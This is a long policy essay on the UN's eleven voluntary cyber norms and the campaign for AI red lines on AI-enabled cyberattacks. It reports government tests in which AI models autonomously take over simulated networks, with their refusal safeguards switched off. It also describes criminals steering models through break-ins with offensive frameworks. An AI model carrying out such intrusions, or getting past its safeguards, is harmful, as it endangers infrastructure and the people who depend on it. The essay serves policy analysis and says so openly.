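# UN Cyber Norms and Red Lines on AI-Enabled Cyberattacks

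## How the UN came to set norms for state conduct in cyberspace, and the call for AI red lines

Since 1998, governments have discussed at the United Nations how they should behave toward one another's computer networks. In 2015 the talks produced eleven voluntary norms. One is that no state should damage another's critical infrastructure, meaning the power, water, health and financial systems the public depends on. In 2026 the talks moved into a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. A separate campaign, which began in September 2025, wants governments to agree on "red lines" for artificial intelligence, meaning things that nobody may do with an AI system, or let one do, for any reason. One of the campaign's examples is a prohibition concerning AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. Since the UN already has norms on cyberattacks and a forum for discussing them, a limit on AI-enabled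 attacks might also take the form of a voluntary norm or be negotiated in that forum.

A cyber operation is a deliberate use of computers and networks to enter, copy from, alter or disable someone else's systems. Examples include stealing a ministry's email, encrypting a hospital's files for ransom, and shutting down an electrical substation. UN diplomats usually write "ICT" (information and communications technology) instead of "cyber". An operation is AI-enabled when an AI system does a substantial part of the work, from helping a person write break-in code to planning and running the whole attack alone. States conduct operations through their armed forces and intelligence services, and some also use proxies, such as criminal or activist groups that act on their behalf. Victims often struggle to establish who attacked them.

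### Norms, treaties and red lines

A treaty binds the states that join it, and a state that breaks one commits a legal wrong for which it owes reparation. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), in which the experts set out eleven norms for cyberspace, describes norms as voluntary and non-binding. Norms reflect what the international community expects and give governments a standard for assessing what another state is doing and intends. They do not "limit or prohibit action that is otherwise consistent with international law". A state that ignores a norm may face public blame, but it breaks the law only if the same act also violates a separate legal duty, such as the UN Charter's prohibition on the use of force.

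The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the campaign's founding document, defines red lines as specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The term describes how strict a rule is but does not specify its legal form, so a treaty, a domestic statute or a company's safety policy can contain a red line. A UN norm could also contain one, though this would be unusual because the prohibition would be absolute but not legally binding.

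### From a Russian resolution to eleven norms

Russia first raised the subject at the UN in 1998 with a draft resolution in the First Committee, where the General Assembly deals with disarmament and international security. The Assembly adopted it without a vote. It then passed annual resolutions asking member states for their views, according to *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (2019), a fact sheet from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Much smaller bodies later agreed on expectations for state conduct.

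The Groups of Governmental Experts, or GGEs, each had 15 to 25 members. The UN Secretary-General chose the countries. Gavrilovic, Grottola and colleagues (2025), in *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations at the United Nations*, write that the choice took into account geographical and political balance, demonstrated interest in the topic, and how often a country had already served on such groups. Because governments appointed the experts, a GGE report was in practice a text that a few governments had negotiated. It also needed consensus, so any one member could block it. From 2019 the UN added Open-Ended Working Groups, or OEWGs, which any member state could join.

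| Years | Body | Members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | First GGE | 15 | No consensus |
| 2009–10 | Second GGE | 15 | Report recommending dialogue on norms |
| 2012–13 | Third GGE | 15 | Report affirming that international law applies |
| 2014–15 | Fourth GGE | 20 | Report with the eleven norms |
| 2016–17 | Fifth GGE | 25 | No consensus |
| 2019–21 | Sixth GGE | 25 | Report elaborating the norms |
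| 2019–21 | First OEWG | All states | Report reaffirming the earlier results |
| 2021–25 | Second OEWG | All states | Three progress reports and a final report |
| From 2026 | Global Mechanism | All states | Permanent forum |

The first group examined how ICTs affected national security and military affairs. It also considered the more basic question of whether the talks should cover the content of information or only the infrastructure that carries it. Governments that regard hostile propaganda as a security threat may want rules about speech, which governments more worried about hacked power stations may see as censorship. The group ended in 2005 without a report.

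Four years passed before another group met. Its modest 2010 report recommended that states keep talking about norms, exchange information on their laws and strategies, and help less developed countries build up their defences. The 2013 report mattered more because fifteen countries agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to cyberspace, and that states must not use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts. Gavrilovic and colleagues call this a breakthrough, which seems fair, since without that agreement a government could more easily have argued that hacking fell outside existing law altogether.

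The eleven norms came from the fourth group, whose twenty members included all five permanent members of the Security Council as well as Brazil, Egypt, Israel, Japan, Kenya and Pakistan. The group finished its work on 26 June 2015. The norms call for both restraint and cooperation. For example, states should not damage critical infrastructure, and they should respond when another state whose infrastructure is under attack asks for help. That December the General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution calling on all member states to be guided by the group's report. The norms thus became a standard for all member states, although the Assembly could not oblige states to follow them.

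Two paragraphs in the 2015 report are relevant to any attempt to add a limit now. In one, the experts only took note of a proposal by China, Russia and four Central Asian states for an international code of conduct on information security. In the other, they left the list of norms open, writing that, given the unique attributes of ICTs, "additional norms could be developed over time".

### Failure, two tracks and a permanent forum

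The next group, which had 25 members, broke down in 2017. Governments had agreed on a list of conduct they disapproved of, but the group's members could not agree on how a state may lawfully respond to a cyberattack. They disagreed in particular about the right to respond to another state's wrongful acts and the right to self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. The eleven norms still stood, because the Assembly had already endorsed them.

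The process split in December 2018, when the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on the same subject. One, sponsored by the United States, set up a sixth GGE, with 25 members. The other, sponsored by Russia, set up the first OEWG. The chairs of the two groups cooperated closely, many countries worked constructively in both, and both groups reached consensus, although their overlapping mandates could easily have led to rival sets of rules. The OEWG finished in March 2021 and reaffirmed the earlier GGE reports. The GGE finished in May with a report that explained the eleven norms in more detail.

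The first OEWG also let every member state take part in drafting the text on norms. Until then, most governments had only voted on what others had negotiated. The group endorsed the existing list of norms.

In December 2021 the United States and Russia, joined by other countries, submitted a resolution that welcomed the two reports and confirmed the second OEWG as the only continuing process. That group worked until July 2025 under Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador to the UN. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, counted 3,210 statements by states and 198 working papers across its eleven sessions. The mandate allowed the group to change the norms or draw up additional rules, but it ended with the same eleven norms. As Dominioni and Persi Paoli point out, a group working by consensus cannot fully reflect every view in its agreed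 texts, and its more concrete results lay outside the norms, for instance in a global directory of contact points that governments can use in an incident.

The final report of July 2025, which the group also adopted by consensus, completed the design of the Global Mechanism. This forum held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive plenary on 20–24 July, under Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN. It has no end date. States will meet in plenary every year for four years, review the forum's working methods in the fifth, and then repeat the cycle. Two informal working groups, called dedicated thematic groups, will meet between plenaries, for the first time on 7–11 December 2026. One covers emerging threats and the effects of technological developments on critical infrastructure, and the other covers capacity-building.

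AI came up at the July plenary mainly as a threat. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a meeting summary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists France, Japan and Brazil among the countries that described AI as a force multiplier. They said it automates the search for vulnerabilities, speeds up attacks and lets actors with fewer resources attempt what they previously could not. The summary also records a request that the new forum avoid duplicating other UN discussions, including those on AI governance. López also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in Geneva two weeks before the plenary.

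### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The campaign for AI red lines developed outside these negotiations. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced the call on 22 September 2025, during the General Assembly's high-level week in New York. Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage it. About 200 prominent people signed initially. By mid-2026 the organisers counted more than 90 organisations and more than 300 prominent people as signatories, including 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award.

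The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao; the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia; and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once ran the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. Some work at companies that the red lines would constrain, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. The agreement has to come from governments, and the signatories urge them to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

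Which red lines, the signatories leave open. The organisers state that the campaign endorses no specific prohibition and that scientists and diplomats will have to work out the definitions together. They do offer examples, such as a ban on delegating nuclear launch decisions to AI and a ban on systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. The cyber example would prohibit "the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". An agent, in this sense, is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision. According to the organisers, the prohibition should cover at least three things:

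- mass social engineering with AI assistance, in which even novices could trick large numbers of people into giving up their passwords;
- autonomous attacks on well-defended critical infrastructure that run through the "full kill chain", from first reconnaissance to final damage;
- the discovery and exploitation of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws for which no fix yet exists) faster than defenders can patch them.

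This example shares the UN norms' concern for critical infrastructure but differs from them in almost every other way. The norms cover what states should and should not do, while the word "release" applies first to whoever builds an agent and lets it loose, often a company or an individual. As worded, a ban on *uncontrolled* release would not stop a government from using the same agent under close control. The three minimum items have little to do with release, since they describe kinds of attack and a level of capability. The example is rough as a draft rule, perhaps because it is only an illustration in a list of frequently asked questions.

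The organisers envisage enforcement through a binding treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that checks compliance. To argue that such cooperation is feasible, they cite treaties such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. Their only precedent that is not a treaty is the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning. They do not cite the eleven cyber norms, although these are an existing set of UN expectations about how states should use a digital technology.

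By 5 December 2026, less than four weeks before the call's deadline, governments had not reached the agreement it demands, but calls for action had multiplied. In early September Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, was still pressing for red lines and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’ as nations compete*, 2026). Later that month leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission jointly asked for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

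On 22 September 2026, however, exactly a year after the campaign's launch, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country opposed any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That would put the deadline in late 2027, and such a framework would not have to include any prohibitions.

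The organisers also suggested a less ambitious goal. By the end of 2026, the General Assembly could pass a resolution welcoming a set of red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could start talks on a treaty. The 21-country appeal is a step toward such a group, but asking for tests and possible oversight falls short of opening treaty negotiations, so even this lesser goal looks out of reach this year.

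### Two questions

Whether and how governments should try again after a missed deadline remains open. For cyberattacks, the UN's record raises two questions that are easy to confuse.

One question is whether a limit on AI-enabled cyberattacks would change anyone's behaviour if governments modelled it on the eleven norms, as a voluntary expectation of states, written in general language, with no inspectors or penalties. The answer depends on what states are expected to do under the norms, whether the norms can apply to attacks that an AI system carries out, and how states have acted since 2015.

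The other is whether the Global Mechanism's members could agree on such a limit. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, an analysis of the forum's first months, gives reasons for caution. Some states think the existing norms are sufficient and want them implemented, while others want new binding obligations. They have not resolved this disagreement in twenty years of talks, and under the consensus rule any one state can block a decision. According to the analysis, the forum's early results are likely to be practical, such as a working crisis-contact system and shared understandings of how the existing norms apply to particular threats.

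Answering one of these questions does not settle the other. Governments might decide that a short, voluntary norm is the best they can get on AI-enabled attacks, but adopt it outside the Global Mechanism, where fewer parties have to consent, such as in the G7 or in an understanding between the United States and China. Or they might decide that a voluntary norm is far too weak for a red line, but still use the Global Mechanism for something more modest, such as confirming that a state that may not attack a power grid itself may not use an AI agent to attack it.

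## What the eleven UN cyber norms ask of states

The 2015 United Nations report lists the eleven norms in about a page, lettered (a) to (k). States should refrain from certain actions under four of the norms and take positive steps under the other seven.

| Norm | Kind | What a state should do |
|---|---|---|
| (c) | Restraint | Not knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful acts |
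| (e) | Restraint | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression |
| (f) | Restraint | Not damage or impair critical infrastructure in breach of international law |
| (k) | Restraint | Not harm another state's emergency response teams, or use its own for malicious activity abroad |
| (a) | Positive step | Cooperate to make ICTs more secure and to prevent harmful practices |
| (b) | Positive step | Weigh all relevant information after an incident, including the difficulty of attribution |
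| (d) | Positive step | Consider how to cooperate against criminal and terrorist use of ICTs |
| (g) | Positive step | Protect its own critical infrastructure |
| (h) | Positive step | Respond to requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack |
| (i) | Positive step | Secure the supply chain and seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools |
| (j) | Positive step | Encourage responsible reporting of software flaws and share information on fixes |

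This sorting is rough because the norm on territory reads as a restraint, but a government can often meet it only by acting against whoever is misusing its networks. All eleven norms use the verb "should", and some are weaker still. For example, states should "seek to prevent" the spread of malicious tools, which a government can do without succeeding. The experts also accepted that developing countries might not be able to carry out the norms until they had the capacity.

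The sixth GGE kept this wording but added guidance on how to understand it. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) follows each norm with several paragraphs of guidance, which the group called an "additional layer of understanding". The guidance is no more binding than the norms, and most of it describes laws, offices and procedures that a government could set up at home.

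### The norm on critical infrastructure, element by element

Norm 13(f) is the only one that directly restrains states from attacking the systems the public depends on. Under it, a state should not "conduct or knowingly support" ICT activity that is "contrary to its obligations under international law" and that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs" the infrastructure's use and operation "to provide services to the public". An operation that fails to meet any one of these conditions falls outside the norm.

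A state conducts an operation when its own armed forces or intelligence services carry it out. It knowingly supports one when, for example, it gives a hacker group money or stolen passwords and knows what the group intends. A government that merely tolerates the group, or sells it software without knowing the target, arguably does neither. Because 13(f) addresses only states, it does not cover companies or criminals acting on their own. The 2021 guidance on this point encourages states to adopt internal controls, putting any operation that may affect another country's critical infrastructure under "comprehensive review and oversight".

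Norm 13(f) covers only activity that already violates international law, and this condition narrows it most, because the norm forbids nothing that the law had permitted. Its contribution is political. It identifies a class of targets, and a government that condemns an attack on a hospital can cite a short text that the whole General Assembly has endorsed. But the accused government can answer that its operation was lawful. In a war, for instance, humanitarian law allows attacks on military objectives, and a power station that supplies an army may be one. The summary at the front of the 2015 report omits the condition, which makes the norm sound like a flat ban, but the recommendation itself, in paragraph 13, includes it.

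The word "intentionally" makes it unclear whether the norm covers attacks that spread by accident. Suppose a state writes a self-copying program to wipe the computers of one foreign ministry, and the program escapes and shuts down hospitals in three other countries. If "intentionally" applies to the whole phrase, the norm does not cover the hospital outages, since nobody meant to cause them. If it applies only to "damages", the outages still count as impairment. The grammar permits both readings, although "otherwise" slightly favours requiring intent throughout, because it presents damage as one way of impairing a system. The 2021 experts repeated the phrase without settling the question. Under either reading, "impairs" extends the norm to attacks that break nothing, such as flooding a payment system with traffic until it stops responding.

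Espionage falls outside the norm because the norm covers only damage and impairment, which are both effects. An intelligence service that copies a grid operator's plans has normally damaged nothing and interrupted no one's electricity. Pre-positioning, in which a state gains hidden access in peacetime so that it can disrupt the system later, also falls outside the norm. The access may be identical to that used for espionage, with only the intended use differing. The norm does not mention preparation, attempts or threats, so it applies only when someone uses the access to cause harm or when the intrusion itself makes something fail.

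Governments have had chances to close this gap. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026) lists new norms that states proposed to the second OEWG. China wanted states to oppose activities that "impair or steal important data" belonging to critical infrastructure. Bangladesh wanted states to refrain from unauthorised access to data stored in another country. Russia proposed that states should not exploit technical advantages to undermine the "security and integrity" of other countries' critical infrastructure, which would arguably cover hidden access as well as sabotage. None of these proposals won consensus, and the gap remains. Because many governments opposed adding any norm at all, this does not show that they rejected each idea on its merits.

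Each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical. The 2021 report offers examples: health care, energy, water and sanitation, education, finance, transport, telecommunications, elections, and the technical systems that keep the internet as a whole available. The experts added that leaving a sector off the list does not mean they condone attacks on it. Letting each state decide allows countries with different economies to accept the same norm, but an attacker may not know which systems its target regards as critical. The 2015 report only invites states to share their categories.

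The phrase "services to the public" leaves out most military networks, as well as factories whose failure would hurt mainly their owners. A government could still class such a system as critical and argue that damaging it breaches the norm, because the phrase clearly qualifies only the words about impairment.

### Attacks launched from a state's territory

Norm 13(c) concerns the country an attack comes from. It is based on due diligence, the idea that a state which learns of harm to others coming from its territory should take reasonable steps to stop it. The norm itself is only that a state should not "knowingly allow" such misuse of its territory, and most of the detail is in the 2021 guidance.

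According to that guidance, the expectation applies when a state becomes aware of a wrongful act or another state notifies it of one in good faith, even if the attack only passes through the state's networks. The state should then take all "reasonably available and feasible" steps to detect, investigate and address it. States are not expected to monitor all activity on their territory, and a state that lacks the skills to act may seek help from other states or from companies.

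The experts also said that the victim should notify the state from which the activity comes. That state should acknowledge receipt, which does not mean it agrees with the accusation, and then make "every reasonable effort" to help establish whether anyone has committed a wrongful act. The guidance sets no deadlines. A government that prefers not to look can plead ignorance only until it is notified, but after that it can still claim that it had no feasible way to act.

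The words "internationally wrongful acts" also make the scope of 13(c) unclear. Under the general law of state responsibility, such an act is a breach of an international obligation that can be attributed to a state. A ransomware gang working only for itself therefore cannot commit one, so on a strict reading 13(c) would not cover its attacks. The 2021 experts wrote as if it did, saying that a state should not permit "another State or non-State actor" to commit wrongful acts from its territory, but they did not explain how a private group could commit one.

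Norm 13(h) partly fills this gap. Under this norm, states should respond to appropriate requests to curb "malicious ICT activity" that comes from their territory and targets another country's critical infrastructure. The activity need not be a wrongful act in the legal sense, so the norm clearly covers a criminal attack on a foreign hospital. States should also respond when a country under attack requests help, wherever the attack comes from. The 2021 guidance suggests standard forms for requests and replies. Under that guidance, a state should offer whatever help it reasonably can but need not guarantee "a particular result or outcome".

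Several governments tried to make these two norms more practical during the second OEWG. In May 2024, according to Kastelic, a group of states submitted a paper on good practice for 13(c), and others proposed sending notifications through the UN's directory of contact points. Both ideas address the slow, uncertain exchange between a victim and the state it notifies, but neither helps when that state is protecting the attackers.

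### Supply chains and malicious tools

Under norm 13(i), states should take "reasonable steps" to protect the integrity of the supply chain, the sequence of companies that design, build and update a product. An attacker who tampers with one supplier's software update can reach every customer who installs it. States should also try to prevent the "proliferation" of malicious tools and techniques and the use of "harmful hidden functions", such as backdoors that let an outsider in.

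The 2021 experts gave more detailed guidance on the supply chain, recommending national systems for assessing suppliers' risks, common international standards, and laws requiring vendors to build in security from the design stage. Independent bodies could certify products, and states could prohibit the introduction of hidden functions and the exploitation of vulnerabilities in products. A government that had a backdoor inserted into exported equipment would therefore act against the supply chain norm even if it never used the backdoor to disrupt anything, so the eleven norms do cover this form of pre-positioning.

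The part about malicious tools is much vaguer. The experts did not define these tools, which is difficult because security testers use much of the same software as attackers. The word "proliferation" suggests that the norm is about spreading tools to others, so a state that builds them for its own forces does not clearly violate it. The 2021 guidance goes slightly further by referring to preventing their "development and proliferation", but the measures it lists concern secure products, data protection and hidden functions, and none restricts who may build or sell attack software.

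That omission has mattered more as companies have begun selling intrusion tools to governments. In the second OEWG, Britain, Canada, France and Switzerland were among the states that wanted further guidance on curbing this trade. China proposed that all countries explicitly commit to the non-proliferation of offensive cyber technology. Kastelic finds that the 2025 final report described a "growing market" for intrusion tools and emphasised the private sector's role in preventing their spread. The report did not adopt China's proposal. Norm 13(i) is closer in subject than the other ten norms to a limit on releasing AI attack tools, but it gives little indication of what such a limit would prohibit.

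### Vulnerability reporting

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to enter or control a system. Norm 13(j) asks states to encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and to share information on "available remedies". In the usual method, called coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the manufacturer privately, the manufacturer prepares a fix, and the public learns of the flaw when the fix is ready or soon afterwards.

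The 2021 guidance proposes legal protection for researchers, who in some countries risk prosecution for testing systems without permission. It also suggests "impartial legal frameworks" for government decisions about vulnerabilities, and measures to curb the commercial distribution of vulnerabilities. The last suggestion comes closer to regulating the trade in attack capabilities than anything in the guidance on malicious tools, since an unknown flaw is often the most valuable part of an attack.

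However, the norm does not call for governments to disclose the flaws they find themselves. An intelligence agency can keep a flaw secret for years to use it. Its government could still claim to encourage responsible reporting by others, and would have no remedy to share while the manufacturer did not know about the flaw. Such secrecy fits badly with the norm's purpose of limiting and, if possible, eliminating threats, but it does not plainly contradict the wording.

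### Emergency response teams

Many countries have a computer emergency response team, which helps organisations contain and recover from attacks. Norm 13(k) gives these teams protection similar to that of medical workers in war. States should not harm the information systems of another country's authorised teams or use their own teams for "malicious international activity". The two promises depend on each other, because a team that carries out attacks would soon lose the trust of the foreign teams it needs to work with.

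This norm is simpler than 13(f) because it lacks the condition that the activity must already be unlawful, although the general statement that norms do not restrict lawful conduct still applies. The protected group is also fairly easy to identify, at least where governments have formally designated their teams. The 2021 experts suggested that states publicly declare they will not use such teams for attacks, and that they separate the teams' work from other government functions. They also noted that many states class the teams as critical infrastructure, which would bring them under 13(f) as well.

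Norm 13(k) still does not cover some activity. A spy who copies a response team's messages may learn which attacks the team has discovered, but could argue that copying does not "harm" the team's systems. The norm protects a private security company that does the same work as a response team only if its government has authorised it as one. The experts also did not define "malicious" activity.

### How the norms relate to binding law

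The member states' 2021 report, as reproduced in a UNIDIR database, affirms that norms do not "replace or alter" rights and obligations under international law. But the scope of norm 13(f) depends on that law, so governments that disagree about what the law forbids also disagree about what the norm covers.

States agree that the UN Charter's prohibition on the threat or use of force against another state covers operations through computers, but they have not agreed when a cyber operation is serious enough to count as force. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026) report in *International law* that Brazil, Britain, Finland and the Netherlands wanted the OEWG's final report to address this threshold, while Israel and Russia were among those who resisted. Governments also disagree about self-defence. Cuba, Russia and Syria urged extreme caution about applying it, arguing that states had not agreed whether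 a cyberattack could qualify as the "armed attack" that permits it.

Most cyber operations do far less harm than a military strike, so the rules that apply below the level of force matter more in practice. One is non-intervention, which forbids states from intervening directly or indirectly in each other's internal affairs. Lawyers usually take intervention to require some form of coercion, and several governments gave election manipulation as an example. But an intelligence service that switches off a water plant for an afternoon without trying to force any decision on the government may not have intervened in this sense.

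Whether it has broken the law may then depend on sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. Austria, Brazil, France, Japan and the Netherlands are among the states that regard sovereignty as a binding rule and violating it as a wrongful act. Other governments have not accepted this, and Israel urged caution about using the OEWG to resolve the debate. According to Gronke and Steinbrecher, the final report of 2025 contains the compromise that conduct below the threshold of force *may* still be contrary to sovereignty or non-intervention. The dispute could decide whether 13(f) applies to the operation against the water plant, because the norm covers only operations that break international law. If sovereignty is only a background principle and no other rule forbids the operation, the norm does not cover it.

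States have a similar dispute over due diligence. Denmark, France, Japan and Thailand consider it a legal obligation, while Kastelic names Israel and Portugal among those that treat it as a voluntary norm. A government that knowingly ignores an attack from its territory may owe the victim reparation if due diligence is a legal obligation, but has only failed to meet an expectation if it is a voluntary norm.

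In armed conflict, international humanitarian law also applies. It requires the parties to distinguish civilian from military targets and to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The 2015 experts mentioned some of its principles without naming the law itself. The 2021 United Nations report named it and stated that it applies only in armed conflict. *Cyber norms* (2022), a journal article on the 2021 GGE and OEWG reports, treats this as progress after the deadlock of 2016–17.

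The progress did not continue in the OEWG. China, Cuba, Nicaragua and Russia expressed reservations about applying humanitarian law, and opponents argued that doing so would legitimise the military use of cyberspace. Others replied that the law's purpose is to protect civilians once a war has begun. The final report recorded only that states had expressed views on the subject.

Even where the law is clear, a victim must identify the responsible state. The 2015 and 2021 reports both warn that an attack's apparent origin in a country may not be enough to attribute it to that country's government, and that accusations "should be substantiated". Norm 13(b) adds a political reason for care, since a mistaken accusation can start a conflict. The 2021 guidance on 13(b) recommends looking at an incident's technical details, scale and wider context, and encourages the two states to consult. Russia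 has argued that accusations *must* rest on indisputable technical facts, while Australia, Denmark and France maintain that the law does not oblige a state to publish its evidence. Victims would often have to reveal intelligence sources to meet Russia's standard, but if they publish no evidence, third countries may have to trust an accusation they cannot check.

### Published legal positions

Governments can reduce these disagreements by publishing national positions, which are statements of how they think the law applies to cyber operations. Gronke and Steinbrecher count 23 states that had done so when the second OEWG began in December 2021, 12 more that followed during its work, and two, Belgium and Slovenia, that published theirs afterwards. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, gives the same total of 37 in October 2026, which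 is fewer than one in five UN members. The 37 include all five permanent members of the Security Council but not India.

Counting regional statements makes the coverage look much wider. The African Union, which has 55 members, adopted a common position in 2024, and the European Union issued one the same year. In 2025 the EU told the OEWG that more than a hundred states had published views individually or collectively. But a joint text reflects what governments could agree on, and may answer the disputed questions in less detail than a national one.

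It is also unclear how much legal force any of these documents has. Scottish Legal News' *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions* describes a study that urges governments to clarify this. A government's stated position can help in interpreting treaties, but the government may have meant it as a legal commitment, a contribution to the debate or a description of policy that it remains free to change.

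## What a limit on AI-enabled cyberattacks could forbid

The eleven norms apply equally to operations run by people and by AI systems, so governments that want a limit specific to AI have to choose what to restrict. They could protect certain targets, require a person to authorise each attack, stop developers from spreading attack tools, demand safeguards on the most capable models, or forbid operations that nobody can halt. The right choice depends partly on what AI systems can already do, which changed greatly during 2026.

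### What AI systems can do in tests

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, measures this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a tester can attack without harming anyone. Its staff give an AI model access to a range and tell it to take over the network. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that in May a newer version did better and also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment.

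| Results published | Model | Range | Runs in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 that finished |
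| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy, the range in the last three rows, is much harder. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no weak path planted for models to find, so a model has to discover a way in that nobody intended. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

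The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that the testers had switched off the safeguards that make the public version refuse such work. The missing safeguards matter more when judging the threat from an ordinary criminal with a subscription than from a government, which may be able to train its own model or persuade a developer to supply one without them.

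The security firm Irregular also asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, but that neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

### What attackers are doing

Real attacks lagged behind these results for months. In late September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

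The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that steer an AI model through the stages of a break-in. Developers originally wrote them for red teaming, in which testers attack an organisation's network to find its weaknesses. Attackers combine them with cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the framework that currently worries the NCSC most.

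The NCSC also found that these attacks exploit familiar weaknesses, that they are noisy and so easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of them. The best models can break into a hardened network without help, but the attacks the NCSC describes mostly involve cheap tools and neglected networks, so a limit aimed at the best models might not affect today's attacks. This gap may not last, since *Cyber chief*, an NCSC press release from November, includes a warning of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

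### Five kinds of limit

Naming a dangerous kind of cyberattack is easier than writing a rule that forbids it. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a private discussion among 76 experts in London in December 2025. The experts listed automated attacks that outpace defenders among the unacceptable risks, but neither of the two cyber red lines in the summary would directly forbid an attack. One covers covert communication between AI systems, and the other covers AI access to sensitive data and infrastructure. The Global Call's cyber example combines release, targets and capability, which are easier to assess separately.

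| Limit on | What it would forbid | Whom it mainly binds |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Using AI to attack certain systems, such as hospitals or power grids | States and their proxies |
| Autonomy | Letting an AI system attack without human authorisation | States and others who run operations |
| Release | Letting attack-capable agents or model weights spread without control | Developers and sellers |
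| Capability | Training or deploying a model above a tested threshold without safeguards | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Control | Running an operation that its operator cannot stop | Anyone who runs AI agents |

A UN norm could reach companies only by asking governments to regulate them.

#### Targets

A limit on targets would extend the existing norm on critical infrastructure, and the public would easily understand it. For example, a state would breach it by using an AI agent to shut down a foreign hospital's computers. The outage would be obvious, but the victim might be unable to show that an AI system caused it, because an agent and a human intruder can use the same stolen password and enter the same commands. The limit would therefore be harder to enforce than a ban on attacking hospitals by any means.

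A limit that singles out AI also needs a reason to treat an attack on a hospital as worse when a machine runs it, since the harm to patients is the same. The best reason is probably scale. A government with a few hundred skilled operators has to choose its targets, but one that can attack a network for $168 may not have to. Even so, the text would need to state that the older norm still covers everything else.

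A carelessly worded ban on attacking certain targets would also forbid security testing that protects them. Hospitals and power companies pay testers to attack their systems, and AI makes this work cheaper. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reports the same advantage in research on flaws in internet-connected devices. An exception for work that the system's owner has permitted would solve most of the problem.

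#### Autonomy

Under a limit on autonomy, a state could still attack, but a person would have to authorise it. The limit's effect would depend largely on what that person has to approve. If an official only has to approve the start of a campaign, an agent could choose its own victims for weeks without breaching the limit. If the official has to approve every command, the agent loses most of its speed. A plausible compromise is to require approval for each target and the intended effect. An agent could then work unaided for 15 hours, as GPT-6.2 Astra typically did on Zero Energy, but only inside a network that a person had chosen.

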